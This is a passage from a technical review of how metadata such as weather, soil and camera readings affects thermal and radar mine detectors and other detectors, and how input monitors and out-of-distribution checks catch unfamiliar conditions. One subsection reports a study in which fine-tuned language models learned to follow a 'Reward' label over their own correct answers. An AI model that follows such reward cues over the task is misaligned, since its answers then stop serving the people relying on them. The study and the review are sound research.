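*Environmentally Informed Buried Object Recognition* (Bragdon, Truong and Clausen, 2022) describes how the US Army's cold-regions laboratory tested the joining method on its plot in Hanover, New Hampshire. A fixed camera took thermal images every five minutes from May to November 2018. Edge-finding software marked regions that might contain a buried object, and a classifier then labelled each region as containing one or not.

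The classifier's image network turned each region into 100 numbers. A second, much smaller network turned five readings (soil moisture, sunlight, air temperature, humidity and air pressure) into eight more, and the final layers used all 108. The researchers compared this classifier with one that used only the images. AUC, the area under the curve of recall against the false-alarm rate, is the chance that a randomly chosen region with an object scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

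| Classifier | AUC, training days | AUC, test days | Accuracy, test days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.901 | 0.510 | 0.448 |
| Image and readings | 0.934 | 0.922 | 0.828 |

The improvement on the test days is very large, but part of it may come from the model inferring the time of year. All regions in one image share the same five readings, so the readings alone can't show which region contains an object. They can help the model interpret the image, or they can indicate how common objects are at that time of year. The team buried the objects on 11 July and pooled images from before and after that date, so every marked region in the earlier images was a false alarm. A model that could distinguish early summer from autumn by temperature and sunlight could therefore partly predict a region's label without using the image. The test days came from the same months, so this would have worked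 there too. Training a classifier on the readings alone would show how well they predict the labels.

The plot was also tiny, at 3.05 metres on each side, and contained four boxes of fertiliser, two plastic and two aluminium, buried 5 or 25 cm deep. Bragdon and colleagues assigned whole days to either training or testing, which kept nearly identical images taken five minutes apart from being split between the two sets. But both sets showed the same boxes in the same patch of soil. The results therefore apply to new days on a familiar plot, much as the large radar comparison tested performance on new lanes at familiar sites.

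Bragdon and colleagues found that even with soil moisture readings as input, the classifier made more errors when soil moisture was high. It also made more errors when the air was close to freezing. The readings could not restore thermal contrast that the rain had removed. The classifier also could not recover an object that the edge-finding software had missed, because it only filtered the regions that the software had marked.

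A later version from the laboratory used six soil and weather readings and again beat its image-only counterpart in New Hampshire. It did poorly when the team applied it directly to a plot in Arizona, but reached an accuracy of 0.847 there after retraining on a small amount of local data. The readings described the desert conditions, but the New Hampshire training data had no examples of how those conditions affect a thermal image. Since the Arizona test also used a tiny plot, the model may have learned about that particular plot as well as about deserts during retraining.

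### Weather readings for a harbour camera

A larger test used images from a fixed thermal camera above ground in Aalborg, Denmark. The camera recorded more than a million images of people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles, each with weather data. In *Who Cares about the Weather?*, Johansen, Nasrollahi and colleagues (2023) trained their detectors to predict the weather from the image as a second task, instead of giving them the weather as an input. They hoped that this would make the detectors adapt to it.

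Three detectors became less accurate when they also had to predict temperature, time of day or humidity. The mAP@50 of one of them, YOLOv5, fell from 0.604 to 0.584 with temperature, 0.549 with time of day and 0.493 with humidity. The humidity predictions were off by 43% to 49% on average, so the added task may have used up capacity without teaching the detectors much about the weather.

Parola, Johansen and colleagues, in *Meta-token Learning for Thermal Object Detection with Transformers*, then supplied the weather as an input. One version joined it to the image as an extra item, or token, in the sequence that the model processes. The other used it to scale and shift the image features. To find out how much the weather contributed, the researchers also replaced it with ones or random numbers, in training, in testing or in both. These are the mAP@50 scores for the larger of their two DETR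 models, which scored 0.469 without any weather input:

| Weather input in training | Weather input in testing | Joined | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 0.488 | 0.471 |
| All ones | All ones | 0.482 | 0.473 |
| Random | Random | 0.475 | 0.441 |
| Real | All ones | 0.469 | 0.087 |
| Real | Random | 0.395 | 0.040 |

Joining real weather raised the score by 0.019, but joining a meaningless row of ones raised it by 0.013, so most of the gain came from the extra parameters. A longer weather history helped more. With 14 readings from the previous seven hours, the joined model reached 0.525, which is plausible because surfaces store heat.

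The scaling model gained almost nothing from correct weather data and nearly stopped working when the data was wrong. Its score fell from 0.471 to 0.087 when the weather values were replaced with ones, and to 0.040 when they were replaced with random numbers. The network can give little weight to a joined token, which is one item among many, but it can't do the same with a scaling factor, which multiplies every image feature.

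Parola and colleagues recommend joining because it keeps the detector near its baseline when weather data is unavailable. Their results only partly support this. The joined DETR model matched the baseline when ones replaced the weather data, but fell well below it with random values. Their other large model, YOLOS, scored 0.440 with no weather input, while the joined version scored 0.404 with ones and 0.346 with random values. Real faults might lower the score less, since an outdated reading is usually closer to the true one than a random number is.

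### Altitude and camera angle

Camera metadata can be more useful than weather data when it determines how large a target appears. *Meta-YOLO* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used seven facts about a drone and its camera to adjust which parts of the image each layer samples: the altitude, the distance to the centre of the view, three camera angles, and the horizontal and vertical fields of view.

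An ordinary convolutional layer computes each output from a fixed grid of neighbouring points, often three by three. A deformable layer learns to move those points, for example to spread them over a large vehicle or draw them together on a small one. Meta-YOLO adds a correction from the metadata to each shift:

total shift = shift from image + 2 × sigmoid(shift from metadata)

The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so the metadata can never add more than 2 to a shift.

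Yoon and colleagues tested the method on 327,023 frames from 62 flights, assigning each video entirely to either training or testing. The small baseline detector had an average precision of 55.3%, averaged over several overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. Adding deformable layers raised this to 61.3%, and adding the metadata raised it another 2.7 points to 64.0%. The next larger detector gained only 2.7 points from both changes together, compared with 8.7 for the small one, so a network with more capacity may already infer much of the scale from the image. Scaling and shifting the features also helped, but less than moving the sampling points.

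### Readings that mislead

All these methods assume that a reading means the same thing in use as it did in training. The simplest way for this assumption to fail is for a reading to take a value that was absent from training. Meta-YOLO rescales each field so that its lowest training value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The dataset covers altitudes from 5 to 550 metres. If the training flights cover that whole range, a flight at 1,095 metres gives an input of 2, well outside the range used in training. The sigmoid limits the resulting shift but doesn't make it correct. In a model without such a limit, the effect can keep growing with the input, as the class scores do in the ReLU networks in the previous section.

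A wrong value can also fall inside the familiar range. If software records an altitude of 100 metres in feet, the number becomes 328 and the rescaled input rises to 0.59 instead of 0.17. A range check would accept the value, and the detector would sample the image as if the drone were more than three times as high.

Sometimes a model has seen each value in training but not the combination. Suppose a team trains a thermal detector in a hot, dry desert and a cool, damp forest. In this data, heat and dryness always occur together, so the model can't learn which of them changes the images. It might learn to require a stronger signal when the air is hot, or when the soil is dry. Both rules would fit the training data equally well, but in a hot, wet jungle only the first would require the stronger signal.

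Site codes cause a different problem at new sites. A network usually stores a row of learned numbers for each site code. If the team reserves a row for a future site, training never adjusts it, so the row keeps its random starting values. Some software gives every unknown site a row of zeros instead, but the model wasn't trained with that row either. Measured properties such as soil moisture can at least show that a new site resembles an old one, while a code only identifies it as a different place.

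Readings can also be correct but late. Parola and colleagues filled gaps in their weather data with the last available value, which is reasonable while the weather changes slowly but not when a storm arrives. The Army team instead used some readings taken after the image. Its station recorded the weather every 15 minutes, so the team averaged neighbouring readings to match the more frequent images. An image from 09:00 received the average of the 09:00 and 09:15 readings. The difference is probably small, but a detector in the field would not have the later reading yet.

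None of these faults changes the camera image, so an operator who looks at the feed will see nothing wrong. The detector's output also looks the same as usual.

### A soil that fits no context

A context model can go wrong even when every input is correct. Suppose a detector has only a "dry" and a "wet" context and treats them as equally likely beforehand. A team takes it to a new soil whose radar background has a likelihood of 10^−9 under "dry" and 10^−12 under "wet". Bayes' rule gives

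p(dry | x) = (0.5 × 10^−9) / (0.5 × 10^−9 + 0.5 × 10^−12) = 0.999

The detector therefore assigns a 99.9% probability to dry soil. The two probabilities must add up to one, so they depend only on the ratio of the likelihoods, which is 1,000 to 1. The result does not reflect that both likelihoods are tiny, just as softmax output does not reflect that all the class scores are low.

To see how poor the fit is, suppose the background is a single measurement, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each context. The new soil then lies 6.3 standard deviations from the dry average and 7.3 from the wet one. Dry soil would produce a value that extreme less than once in a billion readings.

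Averaging the classifiers gives no protection here. If the "dry" classifier gives a 2% chance of a mine and the "wet" classifier gives 60%, the weighted average is 2.06%. The "wet" classifier receives only about 0.1% of the weight, although neither classifier was trained on this soil.

The team could catch this case by checking the raw likelihoods before the system turns them into probabilities. In the single-measurement example, 99.9% of ordinary readings have a likelihood above 0.0018 in their own context, so the team could treat a reading as unfamiliar if its likelihood is below 0.0018 in both contexts. This check would give a false warning for up to one ordinary reading in 1,000, which would add up over a long survey.

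The team has to set this cut-off from ordinary readings, because no single number suits every system. If the background has 20 independent measurements, the likelihood is the product of 20 factors, each below one. A typical reading from familiar soil then has a likelihood of about 5 × 10^−13, and a likelihood of 10^−9 would be unusually high.

Another option is to add an "unknown" context whose likelihood is low but nearly even across all physically possible readings. With a likelihood of 0.01 everywhere and a prior probability of 1%, this context receives more than 99.99% of the probability on the new soil and less than 0.1% for a typical dry reading. Both settings are guesses about soils that nobody has measured, and changing either one shifts the point at which the unknown context becomes the most probable. The system has no classifier for unknown soil, so it must pass these readings to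 a person or another sensor.

Both remedies depend on a change in the background. If the ground looks normal but contains a new type of mine, the likelihoods stay high and neither gives a warning. Checks that measure how far metadata lies from the training values also give no warning in this case.

### Training for missing readings

Engineers can prepare a model for missing metadata by hiding the readings in a random share of the training examples. The model then learns to use the image alone when readings are missing, but its accuracy is limited by the information in the image. In the New Hampshire tests, the image-only classifier did no better than chance on new days, so a similar fallback would have been almost useless. Hiding readings also trains the model to rely on them less, which may reduce its accuracy when they are present and correct.

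A missing reading needs a separate "unknown" value, not a number that could be a real measurement. Sunlight of 0 watts per square metre is a correct reading at night, so if software fills gaps with 0, a broken sensor at noon gives the same input as midnight. The training data must also include "unknown" often enough for the model to learn how to handle it. A fault has to be detected before the reading can be marked "unknown", which is difficult when a stuck moisture probe keeps sending plausible numbers.

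### Camera traces in the pixels

Some metadata reaches a model unintentionally, through faint traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in the pixels. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied how vision encoders come to depend on such traces. In a large collection of captioned web images, football pictures tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so a model can use traces of the lens as a clue to the subject.

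To test the cause, the researchers recompressed the ImageNet photographs with 22 different JPEG settings and randomly assigned one setting to each class of object. They varied how often a photograph received the setting of its class. The more often it did, the more the model's answers depended on JPEG traces. The model's features also revealed more about other properties, such as the camera's make, even though the experiment had changed only the compression.

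When the artificial link was strong, accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs with the same link. A model that relies on a shortcut can therefore score well on a held-out test set that was recorded the same way as the training set. A mine dataset would carry this risk if one camera took most of the pictures with mines and another took most of the pictures without them. Lost camera traces might also explain some of the drop in the butterfly-mine study.

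Training with random blur, colour changes and conversion to grey greatly reduced the dependence. Blur alone weakened the effect of JPEG and other processing but barely reduced that of camera traces. It slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, and might lower it more in mine detection, where a target may cover few pixels. DINOv2, the core of the detector that did best when moved from Italy to the United States, was trained with all three changes. They may have helped, though a DINOv2 core alone did not guarantee robustness.

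Stojnić and colleagues also reduced the dependence in already trained encoders by adding one layer. They trained a classifier to recognise the JPEG setting from the features, and trained the layer to make that classifier fail. This also made the encoders less sensitive to traces that the training had not targeted. The method needs labels for at least one kind of trace, which a team can create by recompressing its own images.

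### A zero that gave the answer away

In data tables, the format of a number can act as metadata. Galal (2026), in *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, found an extreme case in Edge-IIoTset, a widely used dataset for detecting attacks on networks of industrial sensors. Its makers had processed normal traffic and attacks separately. In four columns, the software wrote absent values as "0" in normal traffic and "0.0" in attacks. Researchers who followed the dataset's instructions treated those columns as categories, which turned the two spellings into different inputs.

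Any one of the four columns was enough to identify every attack in the 157,800 rows. Five of six standard classifiers scored 100% in all 15 rounds of testing, and the sixth averaged less than one error per round. After Galal made the spellings uniform and corrected some related faults, the classifiers' F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. The error is easy to overlook because common software reads both spellings as the same number if it treats the column as numeric. A landmine dataset could have the same fault if different people exported the data for the mined and empty lanes.

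Galal then rebuilt the dataset from the raw recordings, with five devices from a model farm. Each test left one device's normal traffic out of training and used it for testing, together with a fifth of the attack traffic. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of attacks and of normal traffic that the model classifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5:

| Model | Soil-moisture, water-level or pH sensor left out | Temperature and humidity sensor left out | Modbus device left out |
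|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.9994–0.9998 | 0.912 | 0.816 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.9995–0.9999 | 0.939 | 0.746 |
| Decision tree | 0.9995–0.9999 | 0.916 | 0.679 |
| Random forest | 0.9995–0.9998 | 0.912 | 0.508 |
| Logistic regression | 0.9880–0.9885 | 0.911 | 0.488 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.615–0.625 | 0.602 | 0.807 |

Most models did well on a new sensor that communicated like the old ones. They did much worse on the Modbus device, which uses a different protocol and controls equipment instead of reporting measurements. The random forest did no better than guessing, although it had scored 0.9988 on a random split of the same data. Naive Bayes, the worst model in every other test, came second. As with the mine detectors in Italy and the United States, a model's rank on familiar data was a poor guide to its rank on unfamiliar data.

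The Modbus failure was probably noisy. The models had trained on attack traffic from the same recordings, so most of their errors were likely false alarms on normal traffic from the new device.

### Language models that followed a label

Training can strongly tie a language model's answers to a reliable label. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions in which the note "Reward: 5" always marked the correct option and "Reward: 0" marked the others. In testing, they moved "Reward: 5" to a wrong option. The models chose that option on 97% to 100% of the questions, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained on the same questions without notes. Replacing "Reward" with a nonsense word in both training and testing made no real difference.

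An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly on average when the notes were removed. They had learned both to solve the questions and to follow the note, and they followed the note when it conflicted with their solution. The researchers tried telling two of the models to ignore the note, but this had almost no effect.

These were text models rather than sensor detectors, and the note pointed directly to the answer. Soil moisture is a much weaker clue to whether a particular spot contains a mine, so a detector has less reason to rely on it as completely as these models relied on the note. The closest sensor test is the one at the harbour, where the scaling model was given false weather data and also failed by relying on it.

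The experiment raises a doubt about hiding metadata at random. In small trials where the notes appeared in only 1% to 10% of the training questions, misleading notes still lowered accuracy, and lowered it more as that share grew. Training on questions without notes had prepared the models to answer when notes were absent, but not to discount them when they were wrong.

Making the notes unreliable in training worked better. On a set of science questions, Jia and Wu compared training with notes that were always right to training with notes that were right half the time, keeping the correct answers the same. With the unreliable notes, the model followed 5% of misleading notes instead of 95%, and its accuracy without notes rose from 86% to 91%. The equivalent for a mine detector would be training on some examples with deliberately wrong soil readings. That should reduce the harm from a faulty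 probe, but the detector would also benefit less from accurate readings.

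## Can a system recognise unfamiliar conditions from its inputs?

A monitor can compare each new input with the detector's training data, without using the detector's answer, and raise a warning if the input is too different. It may compare the image or radar recording, the metadata or both. Researchers call this check out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An input is out of distribution if it comes from conditions or classes that the training data did not represent.

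### Operating limits

The simplest monitor is a list of limits. A team might use its thermal mine detector only when soil moisture is below 20%, the air is warmer than 5°C and sunlight exceeds 400 watts per square metre. Before a survey, software compares the readings with these limits and blocks the survey if any reading falls outside them. The team can use test results to help set the limits. The Army's classifier in New Hampshire made more errors in wet soil and near freezing, so its builders could have excluded both conditions.

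For cars and aircraft, engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a monitor that checks these conditions for a detector that finds runways in pictures taken from landing aircraft. The domain required clear daylight without fog or rain, and a position inside a standard approach path. But the image collection had no weather records, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angles. When the researchers added fog, blur or noise to the pictures, the position data stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the change.

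Limits also miss any condition that nobody listed. If they cover only moisture, temperature and sunlight, the thermal detector will still start above tall grass or freshly ploughed soil. Separate limits miss unfamiliar combinations too. In the previous section's example of a desert and a forest, the training data covered the full range of both temperature and moisture, so a hot, wet jungle would pass both checks. Adding more limits excludes more ordinary surveys. If ten independent limits each admit 95% of ordinary surveys, together they admit only about 60%.

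### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, replaced separate limits with a single distance. They work on environmental maps, where a model predicts something like soil type from climate and satellite readings, often in regions with no field samples. They define a model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error applies on average. (In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts, or folds, and test on each fold a model trained on the others.) The method has five steps:

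1. Scale each predictor by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that degrees and percentages become comparable.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the model, for example the rise in error when someone shuffles its values.
3. Find the distance from the new point to the nearest training point.
4. Divide it by the mean distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
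5. Calculate the same index for every training point, measuring to the nearest point in a different fold. The 95th percentile of these values is the threshold.

Suppose that, after the first two steps, a model has three training points, at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The distances between them are 1, 1 and 1.41, with a mean of 1.14. If each point is its own fold, its nearest neighbour is 1 away, so all three have an index of 1/1.14, or 0.88, and this is the threshold. Two new points then give:

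| New point | Distance to nearest training point | Dissimilarity index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.62 | Inside |
| (3, 0) | 2.00 | 1.76 | Outside |

The version Meyer and Pebesma published in 2021 uses a different threshold. It is the 75th percentile of the training values plus 1.5 times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, according to *waywiser* (2023), a description of software for assessing spatial models. In the example, all three values are equal, so both rules give 0.88.

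Meyer and Pebesma chose the percentile by running 972 simulations on climate data for Europe. They invented the quantity to predict, so they knew its true value everywhere, and trained each model on 25 to 100 random locations. With the 95th percentile as the threshold, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. The error was considerably higher outside the area. These models predicted a continuous quantity from 19 climate readings, so the result is encouraging for metadata but provides little evidence about images.

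The way a team divides its data into cross-validation folds can change whether a new site falls inside the area of applicability. Suppose the desert data cluster tightly around (1,0) and the forest data around (0,1), with the jungle at (1,1). If the folds are random, nearly every training point has a close neighbour from its own site in another fold, so the distance threshold is tiny and the jungle is outside. If each site is a fold, the nearest point in the other fold is about 1.41 away, so the jungle, at a distance of 1, is inside. Both results can be correct, because cross-validation by site tests each model in a climate it has not seen and so gives a higher error, and the area of applicability is only where that higher error should hold.

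A single training point can also make a whole region look familiar. If a faulty reading, say, adds a point at (3,0), a new point there scores zero. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore adds a count of the training points within the threshold distance. A user who saw a count of one would know that little training data lies near the new point.

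The second step has a less obvious weakness. If soil moisture hardly varied in the training data, the model may have learned nothing from it, and the weight on soil moisture will be close to zero. A flood might then barely change the index, even though the moisture readings would be far outside the training range.

### Distances inside the network

Pixel values are a poor basis for measuring distance between images, because moving the camera slightly changes most of them. Many monitors therefore use the features that a network calculates from the image. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features f of a new input lie from the mean μ of a class, allowing for the usual spread of the data:

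D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose two features have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the mean. But their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the features normally rise and fall together and only the second point breaks that pattern. The monitor calculates the distance to every class and keeps the smallest.

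A nearest-neighbour monitor stores the features of the training images and measures how far a new image's features are from the closest stored ones. It needs more memory, but it doesn't assume that the features of each class form a single oval cloud.

Neither distance helps if the network has discarded the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the feature collapse described earlier. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network could tell its three training classes apart without the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, so the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

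To find out how much a better distance could achieve, the researchers trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a team in the field couldn't do because it has no unfamiliar examples in advance. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUC on a difficult set of new classes. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful combinations of features raised its AUC by over 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one unfamiliar dataset made the distance worse at detecting others, so a team would need to know which change to expect.

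Estimating how probable an input is under the training distribution can fail to identify unfamiliar conditions, even when the estimate is perfect. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar readings are normally distributed with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar readings assigns −2 and +2 the same probability density, although +2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Ranking readings by how improbable they are under this model gives an AUC of 0.86. Ranking them from low to high gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing that the change will be upward.

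### Testing a batch of inputs

A single damp radar window may occur by chance, but a thousand in a row suggest that the ground has changed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares ways of testing a whole batch of inputs. Each method reduces every input to a few numbers, then compares the distribution of those numbers in the new batch with their distribution in familiar data.

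One of their tests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the old and new data, which show the share of values below each level. It then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. With ten numbers per input, the researchers ran ten tests and reported a shift if any probability was below 0.05/10. The best numbers to test were the class probabilities from an existing classifier. These served only as a summary of the image, so the classifier did not have to be right.

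The researchers simulated shifts on handwritten digits and small photographs. This is how often the best method noticed them:

| New images in batch | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Waiting for a batch delays the warning. A drone that takes one picture a second while flying at 5 metres a second needs about 17 minutes to collect 1,000 pictures, and by then it has searched 5 km of ground. If the weather changes halfway through, only half of the batch is affected and the shift is harder to detect. Consecutive pictures also resemble each other, so 1,000 frames of one meadow contain much less information than 1,000 independent photographs. A test that ignores this may report a shift over every new meadow. Rabanser and colleagues left such continuous data to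 future work.

Batch tests are also poor at detecting changes that affect only rare targets. In the first section's example, rain cut recall from 84% to 31% by weakening the readings over mines, which made up one reading in 1,000. The cumulative distributions of all readings before and after the rain differ by at most 0.00055. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need about 12 million readings from each period for a gap of that size to be significant at the 5% level. If the background had shifted by half a standard deviation instead, about 95 readings from each period would be enough, whether or not the mines had become harder to find.

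### A monitor trained on damaged images

Generic distances respond to new scenery as well as to fog or noise. Becker and colleagues trained a monitor to respond to image damage and ignore the subject of the picture. For each training example, they applied the same random sequence of effects, such as blur followed by noise and compression, to two different photographs. A small network attached to the detector's internal features converted each damaged photograph into a list of numbers. Training made the two lists more similar to each other and less similar to those of images with other damage. To make the task harder, they also cropped the centre of each damaged image and enlarged it, which keeps much of the content but loses detail.

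The network learned to place images with similar damage close together. The researchers call this arrangement a degradation manifold. They averaged the positions of clean training images to get a reference point. A new image's score is one minus the cosine of the angle between its position and that point, so an image in the same direction scores 0 and one at 60 degrees scores 0.5. A team uses clean images to set the alarm threshold, for example so that 5% of them raise a false alarm, and may need to reset it for a different camera.

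The main test used COCO photographs with simulated damage of 19 types at five severities. Some of these effects differed from the ones in training. The AUC here compares damaged images with clean ones:

| Monitor | AUC, mildest damage | AUC, heaviest damage |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a detector (RetinaNet) | 0.529 | 0.777 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.629 | 0.746 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.659 | 0.789 |
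| Classifier trained on clean and damaged images | 0.854 | 0.902 |
| Degradation manifold | 0.886 | 0.971 |

For mildly damaged images, most of the improvement over nearest neighbours came from training on damaged images, since an ordinary classifier trained on the same data improved almost as much. The manifold itself contributed more for heavily damaged images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images, the manifold method missed 26% of the mildly damaged images and 9% of the heavily damaged ones.

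The average AUC doesn't show how poorly the monitor detected one darkening effect. For that effect, the AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, about chance level, at the first four severities and jumped to 0.98 at the fifth. Some detectors in the drone tests failed well before the darkest level. The two studies' severity scales aren't comparable, but a team that flies at dusk shouldn't assume that this monitor would warn it in time.

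Real weather was harder to recognise than simulated damage. The researchers compared clear images with bad-weather images from three driving datasets, with and without simulated weather in the monitor's training:

| Real weather (dataset) | AUC without simulated weather | AUC with simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow (Seeing Through Fog) | 0.689 | 0.719 |
| Dense fog (Seeing Through Fog) | 0.774 | 0.815 |
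| Heavy rain (Seeing Through Fog) | 0.788 | 0.867 |
| Heavy rain (BDD100K) | 0.650 | 0.885 |
| Heavy snow (DSERT-RoLL) | 0.853 | 0.953 |
| Heavy rain (DSERT-RoLL) | 0.642 | 0.813 |
| Dense fog (DSERT-RoLL) | 0.910 | 0.973 |
| Light snow (DSERT-RoLL) | 0.513 | 0.810 |
| Light rain (DSERT-RoLL) | 0.603 | 0.776 |

An AUC of 0.815 means that in nearly one in five pairs of a foggy and a clear image, the foggy one scored as cleaner. Becker and colleagues also removed images with only weak signs of rain from two of the datasets, so everyday rain may be harder to recognise than these figures suggest. They did not report a miss rate at a fixed threshold for real weather, or measure whether the detector made more errors on the images that scored as unusual.

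The monitor is a separate branch because it and the detector need different features. The detector should give the same answer when an image becomes slightly noisy, but the monitor has to detect that noise. Training one network for both tasks reduced its detection accuracy. The separate branch leaves the detector unchanged and adds 0.67 milliseconds per image.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

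A detector may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened small photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. Nobody can say exactly at which brightness the images become unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard the least brightened ones, 80% of which the network got right. It would also accept all the originals, including the 6% that the network got wrong.

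The researchers then used the true labels of 27 unfamiliar datasets to work out what a perfect OOD detector would achieve. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, rejecting all of them still left more than 7% of the network's errors undetected in most cases. The share was larger when the images showed changed conditions. Better OOD detection could not remove these errors, because the simulated detector already made no mistakes in identifying unfamiliar images.

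The runway tests by Dario and colleagues show that unusual inputs can be only weakly linked to detector errors. Their second monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the undamaged test images. The monitor rejected 19.1% of these images, but the detector was wrong on only 21% of the rejected ones, so rejecting images at random would have worked nearly as well. The check on position did little better, since the detector was wrong on 22% of the images it rejected. Using both checks removed 35% of the images and lowered the error rate on the rest only to 19.5%.

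Damaged images produced both kinds of mistake:

| Images | Detector wrong | Monitor rejected | Rejected although detector was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20.2% | 19.1% | 15.0% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 78.6% | 58.7% |
| Fog, heavy | 29.3% | 94.7% | 66.6% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| Frosted blur, heavy | 40.7% | 71.7% | 43.3% |
| Noise, heavy | 81.6% | 100% | 18.4% |

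Medium fog raised the detector's error rate by only 6 points, but the monitor rejected nearly four-fifths of the images. Medium frosted blur almost doubled the errors and left the rejection rate where it had been. That blur probably left brightness and saturation nearly unchanged, so the picture still looked normal by the measures that the monitor used. (The researchers counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, drew a false box or placed its box with less than 70% overlap, which is stricter than usual.)

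More sophisticated summaries can fail in the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that a network can give a confident answer for a valid-looking image without having found the features it should base that answer on. Batch tests also raise needless alarms. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one side and evaluated it on views from the other. Their batch test detected a shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The test even detected a shift between the official training and test sets of a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes leaned at slightly different angles.

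Published scores are hard to apply to weather because researchers disagree about whether changed weather should raise an alarm. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the common convention that only new classes count as out of distribution. A known object in bad light counts as familiar, since the classifier should still recognise it. "Full-spectrum" benchmarks apply this convention by including images from changed conditions among the familiar ones. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that this makes the task harder. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same changes in conditions to both familiar and new classes, so that a monitor can't score well by reacting to the conditions alone.

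*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead counts changed conditions as something to detect. It describes its comparison of current methods on such changes as the first comprehensive one, although the methods had been tuned to find new classes. A monitor that warns in fog would gain points in this comparison but lose them on a full-spectrum benchmark. A mine-clearance team would want separate warnings for fog and new types of mine, because fog requires another sensor or waiting for another day, while a new type of mine requires new training data.

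### Why check the input anyway?

An input check needs no labels from the new site. Leest and colleagues note that labels are often missing or late, so teams commonly track the data instead. The check can also run before anyone relies on a prediction. In the runway system, both input checks ran before the detector, so a rejected image never produced a prediction that a pilot might trust.

For silent failures, the most useful property of an input check is that it scores the whole image. Even if the detector draws no boxes, the check can flag the image as too dark or blurred to show that the hillside is empty.

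There is also some evidence that error rises with unfamiliarity when image damage causes the unfamiliarity. Becker and colleagues compared 120 combinations of damage type and severity. The combinations that their monitor recognised most easily also tended to reduce the detector's mAP most, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean identical order). The ordinary correlation was only 0.41, partly because the AUC, which measures how easily the monitor recognises damage, can't rise above 1 while accuracy keeps falling. These figures are averages over many images, so they don't show that the monitor's score can identify the individual images on which the detector fails.

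Whether rejecting a correct answer counts as a mistake depends on what the alarm is supposed to mean. Guérin and colleagues count it as one because they judge a monitor by the errors it catches. But a mine detector that nobody has tested in wet laterite has no competence there, as the first section defines it, even if all its answers are right. An alarm that means "untested conditions" is then correct, though it can still create too much work. A monitor that rejects 79% of images in moderate fog sends most of them back to people, who may start to ignore it.

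Li and colleagues suggest that builders should often choose a model that copes with mild changes in conditions over one that reports them. The two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to be uncertain about unrelated images, it became better at flagging most new classes but lost more than 10% of its accuracy under changed conditions, a loss that a separate monitor avoids.

A team can also use the alarm to decide what to inspect. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, then checked the original model's answers against the true labels for the inputs that the classifier most confidently called new. This distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones with a hundredth to a thousandth as many labels as there were inputs, which matters on a minefield because each label may require someone to dig.

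## Can a system predict its own errors without labels?

A monitor that checks only the input can't measure how many targets the detector is missing. Other methods estimate the detector's errors, either for a single image or for everything it processes at a site. Nobody has labelled the new data, so these methods rely on indirect evidence, such as disagreement between models or a drop in confidence.

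### Disagreement between models

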